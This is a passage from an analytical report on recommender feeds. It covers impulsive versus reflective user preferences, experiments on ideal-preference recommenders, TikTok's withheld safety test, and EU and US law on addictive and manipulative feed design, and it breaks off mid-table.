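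The case for serving the impulsive user is stronger than it may look. People know first-hand what they enjoy, and a designer doesn't. Someone can say they want to read more poetry without having to read any, so the answer may describe the person they would like to appear to be. Even a sincere wish may not call for action. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe a guilty pleasure as something a person likes while disliking the fact that they like it, and they point out that having one doesn't imply wanting to lose it. A service that removed every guilty pleasure would therefore take away things that many of its users want to keep.

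Insincerity can distort clicks as well as stated preferences. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) argues that what people do on a platform depends partly on what they believe the algorithm will do with it. For example, a user might skip a video she would enjoy so that her feed doesn't fill up with others like it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that people asked for their preferences can misreport them for similar reasons. Some strategic choices are also reflective in a way the system can't detect, since the user who skips the tempting video is looking after her future self.

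According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies have largely abandoned stated preferences such as ratings because these predict behaviour less well. That makes sense if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it is a poor reason to conclude that a recommender should serve behaviour, because a stated wish to watch less gossip predicts viewing worst for the people who most often fail to act on it.

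Randy's strongest objection to serving the reflective user is that it is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with people's choices for their own good. But a feed has to put something first, and ranking by predicted clicks already favours one of a user's desires over another. If she has asked for less gossip and can still search for it, a designer who ranks it lower is following her judgement. The objection does hold when the designer guesses what she wants or makes the gossip hard to find.

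Even Randy accepts that clicks need to be checked against something else. He would occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to do at that moment, given their options, and assumes that addicts would say no. Another executive would have users review their past activities and minimise what they regret. A third doubts that regret is reliable, because someone who regrets an evening of cat videos might have regretted an evening of poetry more. She would learn from the regrets of similar users with more life experience, or let each user choose a philosophy or religion as a guide. To avoid relying on momentary impulse, these proposals use judgements increasingly remote from the user's own experience of the moment.

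### An experiment with ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the effects of a recommender that serves people's ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used these answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

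In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by one of the models or at random. The models often selected the same article, so the key comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their selections differed. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

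| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

*All rows except the first give average answers on a seven-point scale.*

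People in the ideal group also said they would pay 19 per cent more for the service. A platform that judged the two models by clicks would have chosen the one that left people feeling worse off. Randy's reassurance that users will drift away from what does them no good also looks weaker, because people who used the model with fewer clicks had a slightly stronger wish to return.

There are still reasons to defend recommending what people click on. The ideal picks were less enjoyable, so clicks were the better guide if pleasure is what matters. People may also draw on the same self-image when they say what they would ideally read and whether an article left them better off, so the two answers could agree even if the article did them no good. Everyone read only one article, and nobody paid or came back, so the figures for payment and return record intentions, which are also stated preferences.

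### When the reflective wish is the borrowed one

People can sincerely hold ideals that came from someone else. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. Suppose a recommender had asked about her ideals in her first year of practice, when she still believed in her choice. She would have asked for articles on contract law, but the evenings she spent watching painters at work would have been better evidence of what she later endorsed.

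A harder case is a gay teenager from a disapproving family, who may sincerely wish he had different desires. If second-order desires always take priority, his shame represents him better than his attraction does, which seems wrong.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that on accounts like Frankfurt's, autonomy depends only on whether a person's motives fit together. Someone whose ideals were implanted by a manipulator can therefore count as autonomous. Rival accounts also require that the person can respond to good reasons, or acquired the motives in an acceptable way. Their defenders then need a non-arbitrary way to decide which influences disqualify a motive, since outside influences shape everyone's ideals.

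A wish doesn't deserve priority merely because it is about another desire. It has a better claim if the person would keep it after thinking about where it came from, but a recommender can't test this. It can treat stated wishes as evidence and let the user revise them. *Compass* (2026), a tool for short-video feeds, works roughly this way. Users name a preference and mark it "See More" or "Avoid", and the tool then asks for brief comments during relevant videos to refine it. It keeps adjusting the feed because signals from ordinary viewing can gradually pull recommendations away from what the user asked for.

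### What a feed can teach its user

The lawyer's evenings also suggest that people can learn from their own clicks. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown regards this as a benefit, because being authentic requires knowing what one wants as well as acting on it. Friends and relatives often help people understand themselves, and a feed may pick up things its user has never told them.

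The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to deferring to algorithms about one's own mind. In Doyle's view, someone who announces that he is angry on the basis of a wristband reading has given up a job he should do himself. Brown replies that House didn't defer to anything, because the recommendations only prompted her to ask a question, which she answered herself.

The greater danger is that users draw false conclusions about themselves from what they are shown. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts back contact with her relatives to correct it. An explanation such as "users like you watched this" wouldn't help her unless it made clear whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address.

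Bonicalzi and colleagues add that people are poor judges of their own motives, so a feed may sometimes give a more accurate picture of them than introspection does. But that picture can also be self-fulfilling. A listener the system classes as a fan of some genre hears more of it, and may come to think of himself as a fan.

Giving users more control could reduce this kind of discovery. If Spotify had played only what House requested, she would probably never have seen the playlist. Brown proposes that the system keep finding patterns but show them to users. For instance, it could tell users that they often engage with material popular in a particular community and ask whether they want more.

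### Using shortcuts for the user's own good

In the late 2000s the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that those who arrange options should use nudges to leave people better off by their own standards. They called this libertarian paternalism, since a nudge removes no options. A feed could do this by putting the long article above the gossip, which would rely on the extra attention people give to whatever comes first.

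Khambatta and colleagues see it as a weakness of ordinary nudges that one designer decides what is good for everybody. A recommender could instead learn what each person ideally wants and nudge them towards that, so a user who wants to save for retirement would get different help from one who wants to read novels.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung treats personalisation as the source of the problem. She describes a "hypernudge", which continually adjusts to one person using data on how that person responded to earlier nudges. As with a personalised shop page, users will find it hard to compare with what others see, and it may have changed by the next day. Yeung also doubts that agreeing to a privacy notice is meaningful consent to this kind of influence.

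A personalised recommender can serve people without a single standard of the good life, but it has to learn each person's weaknesses. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares simulated recommenders that choose videos for 150 users. Those given information about either the users' preferences or their irrationalities did better at getting videos watched than one given neither. The two kinds of information were equally useful to the system in this model, but users benefited only when their preferences were satisfied. A company that learns a user's weaknesses in order to help her could use the same information to exploit her.

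Schedl and colleagues are more optimistic about putting biases to good use, but none of their three small experiments tests whether users benefit. In the first, they removed adjectives from job advertisements and found that a recommender then missed more suitable candidates. They also swapped adjectives from more successful advertisements into ones that the recommender had failed to match with suitable candidates, and 12.9 per cent of the missed pairs became matches. They link this to people's tendency to notice what is present more than what is absent. But the bias they measured was in the software, and correcting it does not exploit anyone's mental shortcuts.

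The second experiment was a survey about the "Ikea effect", in which people value things more if they helped to make them. Of 88 people who both made playlists and listened to them, 48 played their own more often than other people's and 18 played other people's more often. But people presumably fill their playlists with songs they already like, which would produce the same result without any bias.

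The third has the clearest practical use. Swedish artists made 4.5 per cent of the tracks in a large set of listening records, but 15.9 per cent of what Swedish users played. After 20 simulated rounds of recommending and retraining, Swedish music made up only 8.8 per cent of the recommendations to those users. A system that accounted for people's preference for music from their own country would come closer to what Swedes play. It is still unclear whether that would make them better off, because plays show only revealed preferences and researchers did not ask the users what they wanted.

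### Consent, transparency and easy refusal

A good result isn't enough to justify a nudge. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish a person's capacity to govern themselves from their right to be treated as capable of doing so. A nudge that fails or happens to help leaves the capacity intact but may still violate the right. Consent, transparency and easy refusal are ways to respect that right, but each has gaps.

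Consent carries more weight when it is specific. A user who agrees to see her friends' runs on the evenings when she usually stays in can picture what she has agreed to, unlike a user who has accepted forty pages of terms. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone's preferences should ask first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. They concede that this might not stop manipulation, since a system could first change what people want to want and then obtain their genuine consent.

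Being transparent about a method tests whether it depends on people not noticing it. A bedtime reminder works just as well when the user knows why it has appeared, but a feed that secretly fills with runners may not. Still, telling users about a method doesn't make it harmless, because knowing about an influence doesn't always weaken it, as Klenk's example of the moderate Republican on Twitter illustrates.

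Refusal should take no more effort than acceptance. Even then, a platform learns little from a low refusal rate. Brown quotes Stray and colleagues, who found that many users don't see the value in using the controls they already have. Most people will keep the default, including one that serves the company.

These gaps suggest holding different nudges to different standards. Since a feed needs some default order, a platform can reasonably choose one that users tend to approve of when asked, tell them what it is, and let them switch. Using a particular person's weak moments is more intrusive, even for a good cause, so a platform should do it only if that person has asked for it. The fitness app's hidden push fails this condition, but a version the user had switched on herself would meet it.

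### Tastes that the system has shaped

Asking users what they want becomes circular if the feed has already influenced the answer. Lankireddy and colleagues found in their mathematical model that a system that aggressively pushes a set of items narrows users' preferences over time. Users whose tastes have narrowed this way may be content with them.

One response is to judge recommendations by the tastes users had before the system could change them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) presents an algorithm that picks a mix of content people are likely to enjoy while leaving their tastes roughly as they were, provided that those tastes are known and the catalogue is varied enough. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed for shifting users' tastes allows some change.

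Ashton and Franklin think such methods overlook an important point, which is that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A food service that protected his current tastes would keep him from developing the taste he wants.

The user's later self is no better as a sole judge. A music service might lead one person to enjoy jazz over a year, while a video feed leads another to resent his neighbours. Both may thank the service, so their approval can't show which change was good. Their earlier selves couldn't have settled it either, because the first thought jazz was noise and the second had never considered whether to resent his neighbours.

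The difference between the two more likely lies in how the change came about. Ashton and Franklin call people's wishes about how their tastes change "preference-change preferences". Most people are happy for their tastes to change through experience and knowledge they have sought out, but unhappy for someone else to change them on purpose without permission. A change has the best claim to respect if the person would have agreed to the process beforehand and still accepts the change after learning how it happened. The jazz listener may well meet both conditions, but the resentful viewer may not if he learns that the feed picked the worst stories about his neighbours because he lingered on such stories.

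A user's impulsive and reflective preferences will sometimes conflict however well informed the user is, and the user has no neutral third set of preferences to settle the conflict. A designer can still make it easy to change course. Someone who regrets a new taste, or is tired of an old one, should be able to stop getting recommendations based on it without spending months retraining the system.

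In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) investigated whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder for readers to change their preferences. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed in 2019. For each period, it scores a reader's interest in a category by multiplying each rating they gave by how well the book fits the category, then adding up the results. Readers count as having changed their preference when their score goes from unusually high to unusually low, with the limits set two standard deviations above and below their recent average. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

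Suppose the limits are fixed at 9 and 3, and a reader's scores for thrillers run 10, 7, 6, 4, 2. The barrier is the sum of the scores between the limits, 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. Another reader, whose scores run 10, 5, 2, has a barrier of 5. The idea is that the first reader had to supply more evidence before the change became clear.

Rystrøm applied this to about 51 million ratings made by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. After adjusting for users' activity and for differences between users and categories, he found that the barrier rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the two decades.

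The rise is weaker evidence about Amazon's recommender than it seems, and Rystrøm himself says he has found no "smoking gun". The data contain no recommendations, purchases or browsing, only public ratings, which people write largely to help other shoppers. Just over 50,000 users, well under 1 per cent of the total, rated enough books and changed enough to have a score, and they were unusually active. Anyone who wanted to leave a category but never managed to is missing. The few observations from the early years have a large influence on the trend. The measure would also rise if readers changed their minds more gradually or rated books more generously, even without any pressure from Amazon.

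He also cites a study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time. It narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, the opposite of what one would expect if the recommender were causing the narrowing. Amazon, unlike outsiders, could settle the question for its own shop by giving less weight to old purchases for a random group of customers and measuring how quickly their recommendations caught up when their tastes changed.

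## Who is responsible: designers, platforms, creators, users and the law

Amazon can run tests on its recommender that outsiders such as Rystrøm cannot, and this matters for assigning blame as well as for research. People and companies are more responsible for a harm if they knew about it, could have prevented it or profited from it. Designers, platforms, creators and users differ in all three respects.

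### Engineers, firms and creators

The engineers who build a ranking model are often the first to see why viewing time has risen, but their control is limited because a manager usually sets the target and approves the release. An engineer who traces a gain to false thumbnails should report it, even if the team's bonus depends on that gain. If the engineer is then overruled, they have done most of what anyone could ask.

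The firm's management sets the objective, sees every test result and keeps the revenue. It also tends to know more than it publishes. Michigan Public (2024) reports that internal TikTok documents show the company knew compulsive use was interfering with sleep, school work and time with family. In a statement carried by OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), TikTok replied that the reporting used misleading quotations and took old documents out of context. Documents that surface in a lawsuit do need careful reading, though TikTok is best placed to supply the missing context.

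Fining a company may have little effect on the people whose decisions led to the fine. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, from November 2025, suggests making senior managers personally liable for serious and persistent breaches, particularly those involving the protection of minors.

Creators know little about how the ranking works, but one who insults readers to get replies knows why they are doing it. A creator who stops loses reach to rivals who carry on. This pressure partly excuses a teasing headline, but not a false one. The firm can change the reward for every creator at once, so it bears most of the responsibility for how common bait is, while each creator remains responsible for their own lies. Blaming one doesn't excuse the other, just as a builder who cuts corners and an inspector who takes a bribe to ignore it are each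 fully to blame if the building collapses.

### What can fairly be asked of users

Users' clicks also affect what the system recommends to other people. If a model learns from a billion interactions a day and one person contributes a hundred, that person supplies one ten-millionth of the data, and skipping every piece of bait for a year would not noticeably change anyone else's feed. But if everyone skipped it, bait would disappear. People accept small duties about litter and air pollution, where individual contributions are also tiny but add up.

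But a person who drops litter knows it, whereas few users realise that the system treats pausing over a video as a sign of interest. It is fairer to hold users responsible for what they do knowingly and what reaches others directly, such as sharing a story they suspect is false or joining a pile-on. More can be asked of the most active users, since a small minority in the Bluesky experiment produced most of the engagement with toxic posts.

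Asking users to protect themselves from the ranking is harder to justify. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects to laws that let companies design and test features to hold people's attention and then leave people to find the off switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the European Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off by default for everyone. The Commission rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the people who wanted action on addictive design preferred having to opt in to such features.

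That figure comes from people who already wanted regulation, so it is weak evidence about the public as a whole. A better argument for safe defaults is that a wrong default is easier to correct when autoplay starts off. Someone who likes autoplay can turn it on once, but someone who regrets using it has to find the setting, perhaps at midnight, when they are least likely to look. Adults who know about a working control and choose not to use it do take on some responsibility for the result, though regulators dispute that TikTok's controls work.

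### Why children and vulnerable adults change the answer

A twelve-year-old is still working out what she wants from life, so neither her clicks nor her stated wishes should count as much as an adult's. Normally her parents would decide for her, but they can't see her feed. The European Commission also observed in its February case against TikTok that parental controls take time and skill to set up. The company can protect her without waiting for a parent to act.

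Debt, loneliness or bereavement can make adults vulnerable for a week or a year. They still have the right to choose, and would reasonably resent an app that treated them as children. But the usual argument for leaving decisions to users is that they can look after their own interests, and that argument weakens when vulnerability makes this harder.

Identifying such people also creates a risk. To give special protection to the recently bereaved, a platform would have to infer who they are, and it could then use that inference to sell to them. Protecting everyone avoids this problem, but causes some inconvenience to people who don't need the protection.

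### The protections TikTok withheld

In 2021 TikTok changed its ranking to break up long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting, but it kept the old version running for 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people. The journalist Olivia Carville revealed this in *Bloomberg Businessweek* on 4 August 2026, from a confidential TikTok document under court seal. In a passage quoted in Carville (2026), *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, TikTok called the decision a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily users and other core metrics.

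TikTok wrote the document in March 2023 to review the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. The company had randomly placed him in the group in January 2022, and he died by suicide the next month. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* (2026), the review found that 73 per cent of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10 per cent broke them.

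The review doesn't prove that the safeguard would have saved him, and TikTok told Congress in 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused any suicides. But exposing people to a serious risk without good reason is wrong even if no harm can later be traced to it, so we can judge the test without knowing whether the safeguard would have saved him.

TikTok calls the test routine and says it has since refined its methods. Its defence is partly sound, because a company can't tell whether a safeguard works without a comparison group. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* treats the 90–10 split as odd, but few people would complain if a company tried a new safeguard on 1 per cent of its users, which would leave 99 per cent without it. The objection therefore can't be simply that some users went without the safeguard.

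Medical researchers may assign patients at random only while experts are unsure which treatment is better. TikTok, by contrast, was already confident enough in the safer feed to give it to nine users in ten. According to The Next Web's account, the company still wanted to know whether that feed was less "sticky", which is a question about its own interests. The test would be easier to defend if it also measured harm. In a letter (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026), Senators Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for every metric the company used.

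The group was also far larger than most purposes require. When a share p of people do something, the margin of error in a random group of n people is roughly

margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose 60 per cent of users open the app on a given day. A group of 150,000 would measure that share to within about 0.25 percentage points. A group of 15 million, a hundred times larger, would narrow the margin only tenfold, to 0.025 points. The extra precision has commercial value, since 0.05 points of 150 million people is 75,000 daily users, but the people in the group gain nothing from it.

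TikTok's own review recommended cutting the test group to under 1 per cent and the test's length from up to a year to seven days. A former leader in its trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the company should have left minors and content such as suicide videos out of the test.

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos. The senators point out that TikTok did not mention the users who would not get these changes. None of the users had meaningfully agreed to this, and a parent who read the announcement might have been wrongly reassured.

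Asking users' permission for every test would be unworkable, because large platforms run them constantly and most concern things like the colour of a button. A general notice is enough for those. A test that withholds a protection from people it might help is closer to medical research, which usually requires specific consent, outside review and a rule for stopping early. A company that thinks nobody would consent to a test has reason to doubt that it should run it.

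### European law in force

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on platforms. It imposes its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| DSA article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their free and informed choice |
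| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | A plain account of the main factors in the ranking, and of any options for changing them |
| 28 | Platforms open to minors, except small firms | A high level of privacy, safety and security for minors |
| 34 | Very large platforms | An assessment of systemic risks, including those that arise from recommenders |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
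| 38 | Very large platforms | At least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling |

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act deals with dark patterns, interfaces built to push people into choices they would not otherwise make. A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start and nine screens to cancel. The article excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law. It also applies only to interfaces, and it is doubtful whether the order of posts in a feed counts as part of one.

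Articles 27 and 38 give users information and an alternative but do not require companies to change the default. Since most people keep the default, neither article is likely to change what most people see. Articles 34 and 35 place the duty on the company, and the Commission has relied on them in its case against TikTok's ranking.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

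According to the Act's preamble, the maker need not have intended the harm. That would help in a case against a ranker that learned a trick by itself, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes most of the practices described in earlier sections. Nobody could plausibly use it against a decoy savings account that costs a customer €5 a year, or a feed on which someone spends twenty minutes a day and regrets it. A feed that sends a teenager with an eating disorder hundreds of dieting videos might meet the threshold.

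### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In the February set, on addictive design, it said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that the screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

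A second set followed in July. According to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), it concerned settings that let minors make their accounts public.

The November findings are about the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects to rabbit holes on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials believe this is the first time a regulator has directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

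Investigators also tested TikTok's remedies. They found that its "dispersion" techniques, meant to vary the feed, don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button eventually stops having an effect. If they are right about dispersion, and TikTok's methods haven't changed a lot since 2022, the safeguard it withheld that year may have protected the other 90 per cent less than its name implied.

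According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that repeatedly viewing permitted videos can harm wellbeing and that personalised recommendations can narrow what people see. It then rates the remaining risk as "medium", partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it removed. But the number of removals doesn't measure how often TikTok repeatedly shows someone permitted videos on the same sad theme.

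The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want, stop relying on viewing time, and make the controls easier to reach. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) quotes TikTok's reply that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent its design and commitment to safety.

None of these findings is final. In the February case, according to EUbusiness, TikTok can next inspect the files and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators will give its view. Only a final decision can bring a fine, of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Outsiders also have few ways to judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

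### Two proposals that are not yet law

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Act would bar children under 13 from opening their own social media accounts and allow those aged 13 and 14 only a "mini account" supervised by a guardian. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that a mini account would limit contacts and cap use at an hour a day. Teenagers aged 15 and over could join without permission.

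Article 9 of the EU's proposed KIDS Act would bar social media and video services from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, lists the article's examples, which include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that make users return regularly or lose a benefit. The last example seems to describe Snapchat's streaks. The Commission had already published guidelines on much of this under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, and the new act would make some of them binding.

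The proposal would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that this rule came directly from the TikTok investigation. Because the rule bars only relying "solely" on these signals, a platform could add one survey question to its formula, give the answer a tiny weight and carry on much as before.

On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 10 would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. A blacklist names ten dark patterns that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

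The text of the EU Digital Fairness Act confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This may be the most important change for feeds, because consumer law could then apply to one more hour of scrolling as it does to a purchase. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, but mainly requires companies to let people switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies could use an off switch to defend features that would otherwise count as manipulation, and wants the text to rule that out.

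The proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act treat a company's ignorance of its users' ages in opposite ways. The Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, but would not require the trader to collect more data to find out, so a trader could avoid the ban by not learning its customers' ages. Under the KIDS Act, the protections would apply unless the company has established that the user is over 18, so a company could not avoid them by remaining ignorant. The drawback is that many adults would have to prove their age.

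The Digital Fairness Act would also redefine vulnerability to include, alongside age and disability, a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. The wording would probably cover a recent bereavement but not ordinary tiredness at the end of the day, when people do a lot of the scrolling they regret.

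The proposal would require influencers to label each paid promotion as an "advertisement" or a "commercial collaboration", and would require the brands that hire them to ensure they do. A creator who posts insults to reach a larger audience, but isn't promoting a product, would have no new duty.

Both proposals still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of turnover for widespread breaches.

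### American courts

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, and the main disputes are in court. Platforms have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. A judge dismissed the Nasca family's case against TikTok on that ground in 2025, and their appeal was pending in August 2026. Other plaintiffs have had more success by suing over features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations rather than particular posts.

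In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman with addictive products, and awarded $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). A higher court could still overturn it.

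In the same week in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation on its platforms. A judge there later ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that the order requires $567 million for a teen mental health fund, along with youth-safety measures. The payment doesn't change how Meta ranks posts, and the safety measures may not either, if they are measures like age checks or limits on messages from strangers. So the ruling can't be counted as a case of a court changing a feed's ranking.

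On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which had claimed immunity under Section 230. CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports that thousands of lawsuits can now go ahead. The ruling does not decide whether the companies are liable in any of them.

Five days earlier, federal judge Edward Davila had refused to block key parts of SB 976, a California law that forbids platforms to send minors an "addictive feed" (a personalised stream based on past behaviour) without a parent's consent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the law also caps a minor's default feed at an hour a day. Davila found that Meta, TikTok and YouTube were unlikely to win their free-speech challenge, but the case is at an early stage and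 the final judgment could differ.

Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Kids Online Safety Act, which cleared a Senate committee in August, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as depression and compulsive use. The House passed its own bill in June without that duty, which members had removed over free-speech concerns. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, judged the Senate bill unlikely to pass in the current session.

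### The case against liability, and the replies

Platforms argue that ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about what to allow and promote, much as it protects an editor's, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Davila argues that such a feed carries no message and is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not to express an opinion.

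A company decides which behaviour its recommender system counts and how much weight each kind gets, so the system does not simply mirror what users want. The Twitter audit found that, for political tweets, the algorithm's selection differed from what users said they wanted. Facebook made a judgement about what a feed was for when it adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a goal. Such evidence makes the companies look more responsible for the results, but it also makes their ranking look more like editing.

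The two points can be reconciled, because a choice can have consequences without expressing an opinion. The maker of a slot machine chooses how often it pays out, but people don't take the payout rate for an opinion. Giving viewing time a high weight is more like setting that rate, while ranking health advice from doctors above advice from celebrities is more like choosing a newspaper's front page. Courts will probably have to distinguish between these two kinds of choice within a single formula.

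Critics also say that "addictive" is too vague to support a law. They have a point, since researchers disagree about what counts as addiction to social media. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by specifying features, as SB 976 does. Its definition is clear but so broad that a personalised stream of piano lessons would count as an addictive feed, because a learner's earlier viewing determines what comes next. The KIDS Act's phrase "compulsive or excessive use" covers less but leaves companies to guess what is excessive.

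The most serious objection to holding platforms liable for design is that this becomes liability for content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes a hypothetical Instagram with the same endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. It argues that nobody would get hooked or sue, so the harm comes from what people post. The article quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the distinction between design and publishing decisions "illusory". Every site has to put posts in some order, so plaintiffs could use the same theory against a small forum that lists the newest posts first.

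The thought experiment shows that the harm requires content, but it doesn't show that design contributes nothing. Experiments can isolate the effect of design by changing it while holding the content fixed. The Netflix study did this by turning off autoplay, and people watched less. TikTok's test of the safeguard it withheld also randomly assigned users to one of two ways of ranking the same supply of videos. Pixel Envy takes that test as proof that TikTok is responsible for what its users see.

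Statutes can address the worry about small sites more easily than courts can. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts small firms from several duties and applies Articles 34 and 35 only to the largest platforms, whereas negligence, as juries apply it, has no such size threshold.

These replies leave part of Techdirt's objection unanswered. The Commission chose lawful videos and attributed the harm to repetition, which the ranking produces. But it worries about repetition only for some subjects, such as sadness and body image, so someone still has to sort lawful speech by subject. A classifier may confuse a patient's account of recovering from an eating disorder with a video that encourages one. A platform that fears a lawsuit has reason to bury both, which would deprive patients of recovery videos they want. Rules on autoplay, effective breaks and controls that keep working avoid this danger,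 because a company can comply without deciding what any video is about.

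## What happens when feeds are ranked differently

A company can remove autoplay without changing its ranking, but to change the ranking it has to decide what a feed should favour besides predicted engagement. Researchers have tested several options on live platforms, mostly without the platforms' help.

### The available changes

| Change | Shortcut it addresses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users what they want to see | Preferring a reward now | The system follows a considered request even where clicks point the other way |
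| Adding survey answers to the score | Preferring a reward now | Posts that people call worth their time gain points |
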